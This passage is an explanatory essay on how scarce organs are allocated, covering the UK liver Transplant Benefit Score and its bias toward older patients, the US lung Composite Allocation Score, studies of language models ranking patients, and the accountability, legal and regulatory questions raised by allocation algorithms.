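In 2013, a working group began looking for the best way to offer livers to adults. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's policy, the group was to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. In November 2014, it recommended offering livers according to benefit "as the optimum".

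The evidence came from a simulation that Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). They built the models on registry data and tested them on patients whose data had not been used to build them. In the simulation, they allocated livers by survival on the list, by survival after transplant, and by the combined benefit score in turn, then compared waiting-list deaths and total years of life with what had actually happened. The benefit model performed best. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* likewise reports that it reduced deaths on the list and maximised life-years across the population.

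The score was designed to maximise days gained, so its good result on life-years was expected. The fall in deaths is more informative, because ranking by benefit can pass over the sickest patients. But the working group had two goals and, at least as the policy describes its task, no rule for trading one off against the other. If one model had prevented ten more deaths on the list and another had produced 200 more years of life, the group would have needed a further value judgement to call either one optimal.

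The separateness of persons is also a stronger objection at this stage than it is to the ranking. Someone who agrees with Rawls could accept a score that puts C ahead of A, because it compares one person's gain with another's without adding anyone's gains together. But choosing a model by total deaths or total life-years means adding up gains and losses across everyone on the list.

A later round of simulations shows what happened when the totals favoured a result that the designers thought unfair. Doctors had worried that patients with liver cancer were getting few offers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* results paper, also from 2021, reports tests of 14 versions of the benefit score on 1,194 patients and 559 donor livers from a single year. The versions differed mainly in how they estimated survival on the list, and all had the same aim. Three of them show the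 choice that the new working group faced:

| Version | Deaths, or removals for worsening health | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, most patient-years | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| 10, fewest deaths | 42 | 23% | 3,725 |
| 14, recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

In reality, 61 patients had died or become too ill that year, so all three did better than actual practice. The group ruled out the four versions with the most patient-years, including version 4, because they gave too little priority to cancer patients, who made up 21% of the list. It ruled out version 10 for giving them too much. Choosing version 14 over version 4 meant accepting 245 fewer simulated patient-years.

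The group's reasons were partly technical. It thought some versions made implausible assumptions about survival without a transplant, and errors in those assumptions could have caused the low share of offers to cancer patients. The differences in deaths are also small enough to be due to chance. But the belief that cancer patients' share of offers should be fairly close to their share of the list is a judgement about fairness, which can't be derived from the total number of patient-years.

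Making the scheme fairer to patients with cancer also made it harder for younger patients to get a liver. Cancer patients tend to be older, and version 14 gave 43% of the livers to people in their sixties, who had received 37% in practice and made up 32% of the list.

### Why older patients score higher

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, measured the role of age. They took the records of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to join the list. The researchers combined the records with representative synthetic data and calculated the scores:

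| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is the UK's standard measure of liver disease severity, and a patient normally needs a score of at least 49 to join the transplant list. The two groups had similar UKELD scores, but the older patients' median allocation score was nearly twice as high. An older patient with a UKELD below 49 could reach an allocation score that made an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. These figures are predictions for one unit's patients, so they don't show how many younger people across the UK missed out on a liver.

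Patients with equal UKELD don't necessarily have equal need. UKELD is calculated from blood tests and leaves out age, and an older person with the same results may well die sooner. If so, the younger group's lower scores partly reflect a real difference in risk. But the predicted gap of about 600 days is large, and Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data may have made it inaccurate. Better data could settle the part of the dispute that concerns the size of this gap.

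The five-year limit is a separate problem. Suppose a woman of 35 would live two years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a man of 65 would live six months without and 12 years with. A transplant would give her 28 more years and him 11.5. If the count stops at five years, she gains three and he gains 4.5, so he gets the liver. The limit removes most of her gain because most of her extra years come after the fifth. It also explains why the two age groups in Edinburgh had nearly the same predicted survival after a transplant, since both were close to the maximum of 1,826 days.

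Limited data is a good reason not to count whole lifetimes. Nearly everyone on the list receives a transplant, dies or leaves within two years, so the registry contains few people who waited longer. A somewhat longer limit might also make little difference. Of the two invented patients, the man would stay ahead until the limit passed thirteen and a half years, and a prediction over that period would be very uncertain.

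But the shortage of data doesn't explain why the limit is five years. The registry already had too little data after two years, and the 2021 working group filled the gap with published estimates from elsewhere. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* applies another benefit model to liver patients and counts only three years. Designers who thought later years mattered could also have kept the five-year prediction and added points for younger patients. The limit therefore reflects a choice as well as a lack of evidence, and the choice is hard to notice because it looks like a statistical detail.

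The score also counts every day of life equally, regardless of how the patient feels. Someone who waits for years, too ill to work or start a family, may lose a great deal without being close to death. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asks for quality of life to count and for the weight on age to be reconsidered. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts often diagnosed in early adulthood. Its proposals went to a review of the scheme, which has since recommended changes.

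### Did the scheme reduce deaths?

The scheme's defenders can point to its results. Allen and colleagues found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Attia and colleagues accept that short-term deaths fell and add that death rates became equal across age groups, which suggests the old arrangements had left older patients at greater risk.

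NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, follows adults on the ordinary waiting list for longer:

| Year of joining the list | Died or became too ill within one year | Died or became too ill within two years | Transplant within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 11% | 14% | 65% |
| 2015/16 | 10% | 12% | 67% |
| 2016/17 | 11% | not reported | 71% |
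| 2018/19 | 6% | 9% | 74% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 9% | 70% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 14% | 61% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 12% | 60% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 13% (half the year) | 61% |

After a bad year during the pandemic, one-year losses have stayed a little below their old level, but two-year losses have returned to it. So part of the early improvement may have come from delaying deaths rather than preventing them. Alternatively, the scheme may have held deaths down while transplants became harder to get. Comparing years before and after 2018 can't separate these explanations, because the pandemic struck and both the supply of livers and the score itself changed. The figures also include patients who received livers outside the national scheme.

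The complaint about age would remain even if deaths clearly fell. If 8% of 30-year-olds and 8% of 65-year-olds die waiting, their risks are equal, but the 30-year-olds who die lose far more years of life. That result should please someone who wants everyone to face the same risk, but not someone who wants everyone to have a chance of a full life.

Better predictions could also create new conflicts. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that predicting patients' behaviour might increase the total benefit from scarce livers. A model might predict, for example, which patients are likely to start drinking again. Its designers would still have to decide whether a patient should lose her place because people like her tend to relapse.

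### Publishing the weights

The United States takes a more open approach with lungs. Its earlier Lung Allocation Score, introduced in 2005, took the days a patient was expected to live in the year after a transplant and subtracted twice the days she was expected to live in the next year without one. This is the formula from the liver example with w set to 2 and survival counted over only one year, so the score gave urgent cases more priority than the UK's liver score does.

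In March 2023, the national transplant network replaced it with the Composite Allocation Score, which has a maximum of 100 points:

| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Blood group that makes a match harder | 5 |
| Height that makes a match harder | 5 |
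| Immune system that would reject many donors' lungs | 5 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Ease and cost of transporting the lungs | 10 |

To set the weights, the network asked patients, doctors and members of the public to compare the goals in pairs. If someone says urgency matters three times as much as distance, those two goals get weights in the ratio of three to one, and a series of such answers gives a weight for every goal. Analysts then simulated the effects of different weights, and a committee chose a set and put it out for public comment. The survey showed what people value, but the committee still had to judge how far to follow the answers, whose answers to include and which simulated results were acceptable.

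The table makes some choices easy to challenge. A patient who joins the list at seventeen gets 20 more points than an otherwise identical patient who joins at eighteen, and anyone can ask whether that gap is too large. In the UK scheme, by contrast, the priority for older patients comes from the interaction of two survival models and a time limit. NHS Blood and Transplant has published the models, but only a separate study showed how much age mattered.

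Published weights don't always show how much each goal affects the ranking. Urgency and survival are each worth up to 25 points, but suppose nearly everyone on the list scores between 0 and 3 for urgency and between 8 and 20 for survival. Survival would then decide most rankings, even though the weights are equal. People asked which goal matters more won't see this unless they also know how widely patients differ on each one. Age can also affect the survival prediction, so the 20 points for children may not be its only influence.

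The network has to keep checking how the weights affect patients in practice. Patients with blood group O can only receive lungs from group O donors, and their chances of a transplant fell after the new score began. Later in 2023, the network gave them more points. The change required evidence of who was losing out and a judgement that their blood group shouldn't keep them from getting a transplant.

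### Language models that rank patients

Users can ask a language model to rank patients, even though it has no published table of weights. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) starts with triage, the decision about who needs care first, because AI models already help with it. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher who also worked on the growth hormone demonstration, calls for an international effort to record how professionals and the public make such decisions and how they think people should make them.

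He had tested language models on triage in 2024, in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models for Categorical Decisions*. He gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced pairs of simulated patients and compared their choices with an expert's preferences, before and after trying to align the models with those preferences. The effect varied widely, and some models that had agreed well with the expert beforehand agreed less afterwards. Small changes to the preferences used as the standard also changed which model came out best. A hospital therefore can't pick the "best aligned" model for triage until it has decided whose priorities the model should follow.

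In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini and colleagues asked several language models to choose between patients who differed in characteristics that people consider relevant, then compared the answers with human choices. The models often weighted these characteristics very differently from people. They also rarely declined to choose, even when offered a coin toss, while people were more willing to say that neither patient had the better claim.

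That reluctance matters because a lottery is one of the recognised principles of fair allocation, and Taurek would use it far more often than most people. If a model always picks one patient, its users may assume that patient had the stronger claim. The researchers trained the models on a small number of examples, which made them more consistent and more likely to leave a choice undecided. But the examples came from people, so matching them shows only that a model has learned those people's priorities.

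In a larger experiment, reported in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. They repeated each case, changing only the description of the patient's background. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for some groups, including patients described as Black and homeless. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as wealthy.

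With a single patient, an unnecessary scan mainly wastes her time and somebody's money, but in a crowded emergency department it also delays the next person who needs the scanner. Most people would call it a mistake to move a patient up the queue because she is rich, and the experiment is good evidence that models can make that mistake. Homelessness is a harder case because it can affect both a patient's medical risk and what happens to her after discharge. A model that never changed its answer for homeless patients would ignore those risks, but if changing the answer makes someone else wait longer, there has to be a defensible reason for it.

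## Who is accountable for the patient who was passed over?

In the invented example of three liver patients, the UK's score put C first because a transplant would add 1,100 days to his life. Patient A would have gained 700 days, but she had only 200 left without one. If A dies waiting, her family might complain that the predictions were wrong, that the liver should have gone to the sickest patient, or that somebody at a hospital made a mistake.

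Who has to answer the patient depends partly on what kind of claim the ranking is. If it is purely technical, the only question is whether it was correct, and the people who built and tested the models must answer for their accuracy. If it is a value judgement, accurate predictions aren't enough to justify it, and someone with the authority to decide who comes first must take responsibility for the weights and defend them. If it is a technical result relative to a chosen goal, both duties apply and may fall on different people. The statisticians should be able to show that A would probably have lived about 200 days, but they need to defend putting C first only if they also chose the goal.

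### Who decided that C should get the liver?

In 2014, a working group recommended ranking patients by benefit. The current allocation policy of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) lists the Liver Advisory Group as its author. A clinical audit group within NHSBT approved the latest version in August 2025. According to the British Liver Trust, NHSBT's senior managers make the final decisions about how liver transplants work in the UK.

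Allen and colleagues built the survival models from the national transplant registry, and NHSBT's statisticians help to monitor the scheme. A's transplant centre supplied the test results that went into her score. C's doctors accepted the liver for him, but they had to judge only whether it suited him, and they never compared him with A.

| The family's complaint | Who should answer it | What they would need to show |
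|---|---|---|
| The models underestimated what A would gain | The statisticians who built and tested the models | How well the predictions have matched the outcomes of similar patients |
| A's test results were out of date | Her transplant centre | What it sent, and when |
| The sickest patient should come first | The Liver Advisory Group and NHSBT's senior managers | Why they chose benefit over need |
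| The liver was unsuitable for C | C's transplant team | What they knew about the liver and about C when they accepted it |

These duties overlap in practice. The scheme's models for patients without cancer originally took account of whether a patient was in hospital, a statistically significant factor. In May 2023, NHSBT set its effect to zero after two of the scheme's committees discussed it. A committee might do this for the technical reason that it distrusts the data, or because it judges it unfair to give someone priority for being in hospital. Patients who lost points need to know which it was.

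NHSBT's statisticians also say that in changing the scheme they aim to make sure "no patients are disadvantaged". That is possible if it means that no group should lose out unfairly, but not if it means that nobody should lose out at all, because while livers are scarce, a change that moves one patient up the list moves another down.

### Whose values does the decision express?

Zeiser separates three questions that people often treat as one when they ask who is responsible for a decision:

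- Accountability concerns who deserves blame or praise, which usually requires that they knew what they were doing and had control over it.
- Answerability concerns who can explain and justify the decision.
- Attributability concerns whose values the decision expresses.

The person blamed for a decision may not have made it or be able to explain it. A manager may take the blame for a decision her employee made. A doctor who carelessly relied on a black-box program may deserve blame even though she can't explain its recommendation.

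Zeiser illustrates attributability with the example of Susan, a recruiter at a large company. She wants a diverse workforce, sometimes puts specialist skills first and is wary of workaholics. Pressed for time, she uses a program to rank the applicants, but she can't see how it weighs experience against education. If she follows the ranking, values she never endorsed will have shaped her choice. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It can arise even when the program makes no error and its priorities happen to match hers, because she can't endorse priorities she doesn't know about.

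Bob at least knows that his program maximises QALYs. But if he thinks this is the wrong goal for Alice and follows the program only because of its good record, his recommendation expresses a judgement he doesn't hold.

Zeiser suggests three ways to close the gap. Developers can reveal the program's values so that users can decide whether to endorse them, let users adjust those values, or leave value judgements out of the program. The last is hard because even a program that only describes can favour some goals over others.

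Adjustable values would also defeat the purpose of a national liver scheme, because each transplant centre could choose the weights that favoured its own patients. A better comparison is with a judge who applies a law she would have voted against. Her sentence may not express her own values, but everyone knows who made the law and who applied it. Similarly, C's surgeon doesn't have to agree that benefit matters more than need, provided that the people who chose benefit will defend it.

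But the gap may reappear among those people. Ranking by days gained over five years tends to favour older patients. If the committee members who adopted the rule didn't realise how strong this effect was, nobody judged that age should count so heavily. They are still accountable for the effect, since they could have tested for it. Once Attia and colleagues had measured the effect, the committee could decide whether to accept it.

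### When a doctor disagrees with the program

Doctors who don't share a program's values, or who doubt its predictions, have to decide whether to follow it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. An imaginary program called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would withhold them and monitor the patient closely. The evidence on such small clots is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. PE-TER's record in recommending treatments is about as good as human doctors'.

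Pozzi and colleagues find three general rules for such disagreements in earlier work:

- The doctor should defer to the program. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens consider this reasonable when both are equally confident, because the program has probably learned from several experts.
- The doctor should be free to overrule the program, for instance when she can't verify its output.
- The doctor should ask a colleague for a second opinion, as Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel recommend.

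Pozzi and colleagues accept that each rule is sometimes right, but they think a doctor should first work out what kind of disagreement she faces. The program may recognise patterns in thousands of records that she would miss. The patient can also tell her things that are missing from the program's data. In their example, the patient is worried about bleeding because of a bad experience with these drugs. The doctor and the program could also both be wrong, or each be partly right.

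An invented example shows why the kind of disagreement matters. Suppose the full dose would lower the patient's risk of another serious clot by three percentage points and raise her risk of major bleeding by four. If a bleed is half as bad as a clot, the harm counts as two points against a benefit of three, and the drug is worth taking. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the harm counts as four points and the drug isn't worth taking. Dr Parker could therefore accept every probability PE-TER gives and still disagree with its choice of treatment. A second doctor's opinion wouldn't settle that disagreement, but the patient could say how bad a bleed would be for her.

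Now suppose they agree that a bleed is half as bad as a clot, but Dr Parker thinks the patient's history raises the added risk of bleeding to seven points. The harm then counts as three and a half points, which is more than the benefit. This disagreement is about a fact, so a specialist in bleeding disorders or better data could help to resolve it, but the patient's preferences couldn't.

Resolving a disagreement between the doctor and the program takes time, and Pozzi and colleagues note that up to 30% of people with an untreated clot in the lung die, although small clots are less dangerous. Hospitals probably need a default rule for emergencies, and someone must be accountable for that rule too. When there is time, asking what the disagreement is about seems better than always deferring to the program or always overruling it, because the doctor must eventually explain the treatment to the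 patient. Citing the program's good record explains very little if the program was wrong about how much the patient minds bleeding.

Doctors can't overrule a liver ranking in the same way. A's consultant may believe, perhaps rightly, that the score badly underestimates A's need. But if the consultant could move A to the top of the list, C would go without a liver and his doctor would have had no say. Someone responsible for both patients has to hear the objection.

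### Justifying a treatment to the patient

When only one patient is involved, Muralidharan and colleagues think that the doctor owes her more than a good choice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What benefits a patient depends on her circumstances and priorities, and respect for her autonomy also requires doctors to take these into account. So a treatment should fit her values.
2. She is also entitled to understand why it fits them.
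3. A black-box program gives no reasons for its recommendation, so it doesn't help her or her doctor to see whether the treatment fits.
4. The recommendation therefore doesn't justify the treatment to her, even if it is the right one.

The second step is the most controversial. Muralidharan and colleagues defend it with the example of a doctor who tells a patient, in effect, "Trust me, I've known you for thirty years and this is the best option for you." Even if he is right and she has every reason to believe him, they find his behaviour objectionable because he has taken over a decision about her body. She needs an account that connects the treatment to her own priorities, so that she can think it through for herself.

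Bob can't give Alice such an account. If he follows the program, he may be imposing QALYs on her, and if he ignores it, he loses information that could have helped her. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that a value-flexible program would fully solve this, because its developers would struggle to anticipate every event that could change what a patient wants, such as the birth of a grandchild. They propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI, which would set out the value considerations explicitly to give doctor and patient a starting point for discussion.

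Some patients would find this demand excessive. A woman who has trusted her doctor for thirty years may be glad to leave a decision to him, and if she has told him so, he isn't taking it away from her. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what doctors should be able to offer. It also doesn't require anyone to understand how the computer produces its estimates. If Bob could show Alice reliable estimates of her chance of living until the birth and of how ill the chemotherapy would make her, they could work out a justification together.

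A's case is different because no explanation could show her that the decision fits her values. She wanted to live, and the liver went to someone else. The most anyone can offer her is a reason she could recognise as fair even though she lost. That reason would have to be general, because C and everyone else on the list could ask for the same explanation.

### Published rules and bedside discretion

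Defenders of allocation scores can argue that they make such reasons easier to find. When a doctor chooses between two patients at the bedside, she may not write down why, and the patient she passes over may never learn that there was a choice. When a health service publishes a formula, it commits to its priorities before anyone knows who will benefit, and anyone can examine the formula.

The dispute about age supports this argument. Attia and colleagues could recalculate patients' scores and show which groups the scores favoured. Nobody could do this for the private judgements that transplant doctors made before 2018, which may have favoured some groups just as strongly.

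A published formula can still be hard to understand. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations described the calculation as complex and somewhat abstract, and wrote that the weight given to each factor "is not clear". They wanted independent experts to review it and NHSBT to explain it in terms patients could follow. They feared that patients who couldn't understand the score would lose trust in their doctors, and that misinformation about who was losing out would spread.

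Discretion also helps some patients whom the formula disadvantages. Local doctors still decide who receives a liver when the donor died after their heart stopped. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the official review, this has been "a lifeline for some PSC patients", because their doctors could make up for low scores in the national scheme. The charity wants to keep the arrangement until a new scheme has proved fair.

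A doctor who knows that a young patient has been too ill to work for two years has information that the score leaves out. But she may also know nothing about an equally ill patient at another hospital, or find one patient more sympathetic than another. A health service can allow doctors some discretion and still require them to record their reasons. Published weights seem to provide more accountability than discretion does for how a scheme treats whole groups of patients. They are less useful to a patient whose circumstances the designers didn't foresee, unless she can ask someone to reconsider her case.

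### What would make the decision reasonable?

The American philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a theory about this in the 1990s, after studying how health insurers decided which treatments to cover. They thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about which principle of fairness was right. People who disagree about the principle may still accept a decision if the process that produced it was fair. Daniels and Sabin called their standard accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

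- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone it affects.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

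The UK liver scheme partly meets the publicity condition. NHSBT has published the policy and the statistical models. But according to PSC Support, the draft review attributed criticism of the scheme to its complexity and lack of full transparency, and recommended a simpler design and a tool for calculating priority scores. Such a tool could have shown A her score and how a worse blood test would have changed it.

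The relevance condition is easier to meet, because fair-minded people could accept need, utility or benefit as a reason for giving someone a liver. The British Liver Trust says that all three goals matter, but that they can't be given equal weight because each would lead to a different person being chosen. It also explains that waiting time doesn't affect most patients' priority, because research shows that it doesn't help to achieve any of these goals. That reason is technical once the goals are fixed, but a patient who thinks that a long wait creates a claim of its own would say that the list of goals was too short.

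The condition can therefore rule out bad reasons, such as a patient's wealth, without showing that C should come before A. Someone who believes the sickest patient has the strongest claim could agree that NHSBT acted reasonably and still think it gave the liver to the wrong person.

### The review and the appeals panel

The scheme's review is the best evidence on whether NHSBT will revise it. The British Liver Trust invited liver recipients, people waiting for a transplant and their families to complete a survey about the scheme, and expected a final report by summer 2025. PSC Support advertised two webinars on 23 September where patients and charities could hear and comment on the draft recommendations, and published its own response six days later. The committee had finished by the end of the year, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*, a newsletter from the medical director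 of NHSBT's transplant directorate.

PSC Support's response describes these recommendations in the September draft:

- a score based on need, including clinical factors beyond UKELD and measures of quality of life
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a single system for liver disease, cancer and the variant syndromes, with standard extra points for patients with certain diagnoses
- an appeals process for patients who want to challenge their priority, to begin immediately

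The first of these would change the scheme's goal. It would probably have put A ahead of C without any change in either patient's health or the accuracy of the predictions. The draft also acknowledged that the risk of death doesn't fully measure need, and that doctors lack well-tested tools for measuring quality of life in these patients.

Ian Rowe, who co-wrote Attia and colleagues' study of age, is one of the two people leading the changes, which suggests that NHSBT took its critics seriously. But the changes are still only recommendations. PSC Support reports that NHSBT had left some earlier agreed changes to the scheme unimplemented for more than five years, which it calls "deeply concerning". Patients who died during those years did not benefit from the agreed changes.

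Public pressure has since changed the rules for another organ, the heart. Under the old rules, children were behind adults in the queue for a heart if the donor was 16 or over. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children were waiting five times longer than adults, and that doctors and families campaigned for a change. On 2 December 2026, NHSBT announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. The campaigners could identify the rule they objected to, but families who are too ill, too few or too isolated to campaign also need a way to challenge a rule.

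In the UK, a transplant centre can already appeal on behalf of a liver patient who doesn't meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. The National Appeals Panel, set up in 2011, hears these appeals. It has a non-voting chair and two representatives from each of the seven transplant centres. Each centre has one vote, except the one that submitted the appeal, and at least four of the other six must agree. The panel's criteria include a better than 50% chance of living for five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. It also considers whether the patient has more than a 9% chance of dying of liver disease within a year without a transplant, or a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve.

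From 2011 to 2020, transplant centres submitted 149 appeals. The panel approved 128 and declined 19, and the centres withdrew two. Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 had a transplant. Their survival rate was 98% at one year and 90% at five years. The other 23 had no transplant, most often because they became too ill while waiting. Twelve of the 19 declined appeals were for patients with cancer.

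These results suggest that the panel helped people whom the ordinary rules would have excluded and who did very well. They don't show that it was right to decline the others, since none of those patients had a transplant. The high approval rate may also mean that the centres submitted only their strongest cases. Doctors make the appeals, so a patient can't reach the panel without her centre's support, and nobody on the panel votes on behalf of patients or the public.

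The panel couldn't have helped A in any case, because it decides who may join the list and she was already on it. A successful appeal doesn't give a patient extra priority. The review's proposal to allow appeals about priority would fill that gap. Those appeals would be harder to judge fairly, because moving one patient up the list pushes others down, and the others won't be there to argue their side.

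The scheme is weakest on enforcement. NHSBT runs it, employs the statisticians who help to monitor it and approves its policies. A monitoring committee checks the results, and the seven patient organisations asked for patients and the public to take part in it. Manas's bulletin reports that the groups that advise NHSBT on each organ now all have patient members, and that their meetings are valid only if patient members attend. That makes it harder for an advisory group to overlook patients, although an outside body with the power to require changes would be a stronger safeguard.

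### What doctors must tell patients under UK law

British courts treat part of a medical decision as the profession's to make and part as the patient's. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk, partly because she thought women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities.

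The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Medical opinion therefore doesn't determine which risks a doctor must disclose. Under this rule, Bob would probably have to tell Alice about chemotherapy, because he considers it a reasonable option and knows why six more months matter to her.

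In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court considered who decides which alternatives are reasonable. A man had died after a cardiologist decided not to offer him anti-inflammatory drugs for suspected inflammation around the heart. The court held that a doctor needn't mention a treatment she considers unreasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. In the judges' example, a doctor who properly judges that only four of ten possible treatments are reasonable must tell the patient about those four but needn't mention the other six.

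Reducing ten options to four can involve value judgements, since a doctor may rule out a treatment because its benefit seems too small to be worth the trouble. If a program picks the four that the doctor sees, she may never have judged the other six. *McCulloch* didn't involve software, so it leaves open whether she could still claim to have used her clinical judgement.

Neither case gives A a right to a liver. Patients can ask a court to review a public body's decision, but British judges are reluctant to decide who should receive scarce treatment. In 1995, the Court of Appeal refused to order an English health authority to pay for further leukaemia treatment for a ten-year-old girl. The court said it couldn't judge how best to spend a limited budget for the benefit of the most patients. It could ask whether the authority had acted lawfully and rationally, which gives patients some protection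 against an arbitrary ranking but wouldn't help someone who had lost out under a reasonable one.

### Can a legal standard of medical judgement be free of values?

Texas abortion law depends on the idea that a question about treatment has an objective answer. The state allows an abortion if, "in the exercise of reasonable medical judgment", a pregnant woman has a life-threatening condition that puts her at risk of death or of serious damage to a major bodily function. A judgement is reasonable if a reasonably prudent physician who knew the case would make it. Ohio's constitution, by contrast, protects an abortion late in pregnancy if the patient's own doctor judges that her life or health requires it.

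*Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* argues that the Texas standard doesn't correspond to anything in medicine. Medical judgement draws on scientific evidence, the patient's values and the doctor's values, and a court can check only the first two against something outside the doctor's mind. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness needs a life-saving operation but refuses a blood transfusion. Two equally skilled surgeons may agree on her chance of surviving the operation without a transfusion and still disagree about whether to operate. On this argument, doctors can likewise agree on the risks of a pregnancy and disagree about whether those risks make an abortion necessary.

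The Texas Supreme Court took the opposite view in *State v. Zurawski* (2024), ruling that the law is not ambiguous, largely because the standard is objective. It had said in an earlier case that reasonable medical judgement doesn't mean every doctor would reach the same conclusion. This answers part of the objection, since an objective standard can allow a range of reasonable values. A court would then ask whether the doctor's judgement fell within that range.

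Even with the court's answer, the standard still involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide where the range ends. A doctor in Texas who guesses wrong could go to prison, so she may turn a patient away well before the evidence requires her to. An algorithm might predict a 4% risk of death very accurately, but the legislature, the court or the developer would still have to decide whether 4% was "serious".

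### How regulators treat the software

European law puts more emphasis on what a system is for. Zeiser notes that Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. This right offers limited protection if a doctor formally makes the decision but approves whatever the computer recommends.

The EU's AI Act lists systems for the triage of emergency patients as high-risk, however accurate they are. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and design the system so that a person can override it. A patient whom such a system seriously affects will be able to ask the hospital to explain clearly what part the system played in the decision. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk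 duties until 2 December 2027 for emergency triage and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

These duties would help a patient find out that a program had moved her down the queue, but they do much less to settle what the queue should be for. A hospital could meet the technical requirements with a program that saved the most lives or with one that put the sickest first.

Under a 2016 American statute, some programs that support medical decisions don't count as medical devices if doctors can independently review the basis for their recommendations and needn't rely mainly on them. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised that a program fell outside this exemption if it gave one specific treatment recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed that position, saying that it doesn't intend to enforce the rules for devices against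 a program that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

This makes sense when no reasonable doctor would choose anything else. Adding a useless drug to a list with the right antibiotic wouldn't give anyone more control. But "clinically appropriate" can hide a choice of goal. A developer who cared only about QALYs might think palliative care was the only appropriate option for Alice, while one who cared about survival might think the same of chemotherapy. A doctor who could review the basis for the recommendation might notice this, so the condition about independent review matters more when the program offers only one answer.

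### Labels for a program's values

None of these rules requires developers to state which values they have built into a program. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal in the journal *NEJM AI* to disclose those values on "Values In the Model" labels. Isaac Kohane led the work, and the consortium's chair, the lawyer Susan Wolf, was a co-author. They point out that one program might put saving money first, while another favours patients' autonomy or aggressive treatment.

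For the liver score, a label might read: "Ranks patients by expected days of life gained over five years. Counts all days equally. Does not measure quality of life. Tends to rank older patients above younger ones with equally severe disease." The designers could have written the first three sentences as soon as they chose the formula. To write the fourth, they would have had to test the score on different groups of patients. A requirement to publish a label might have made them run those tests before the scheme began, and the committee would then have had to decide whether the effect of age was acceptable.

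Labels would also help with the attributability gap. Bob could see that a program maximised QALYs and decide whether he endorsed that goal for Alice, and a hospital could compare two programs before buying either. If a patient later complained, neither Bob nor the hospital could claim not to have known what the program was designed to maximise.

A label for a language model would be much less reliable. No single formula contains the model's priorities, so somebody has to infer them from its answers. The weights that Chandak and colleagues inferred shifted when other physicians relabelled the dilemmas, and they also differed between two versions of an OpenAI model. An accurate label could be out of date after the next software update. A hospital that trusted it might then check the model's advice less carefully than it would without a label.

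Disclosure also doesn't change who chooses the values. A clear label would have told A on the day she joined the list that the scheme put days gained ahead of urgency. She could have complained to her doctor, who had no power to change the ranking, or supported a campaign that might have taken years. For the label to help her while she was still waiting, someone with authority over the list would have had to hear her objection, give reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and consider what C would lose if she won.
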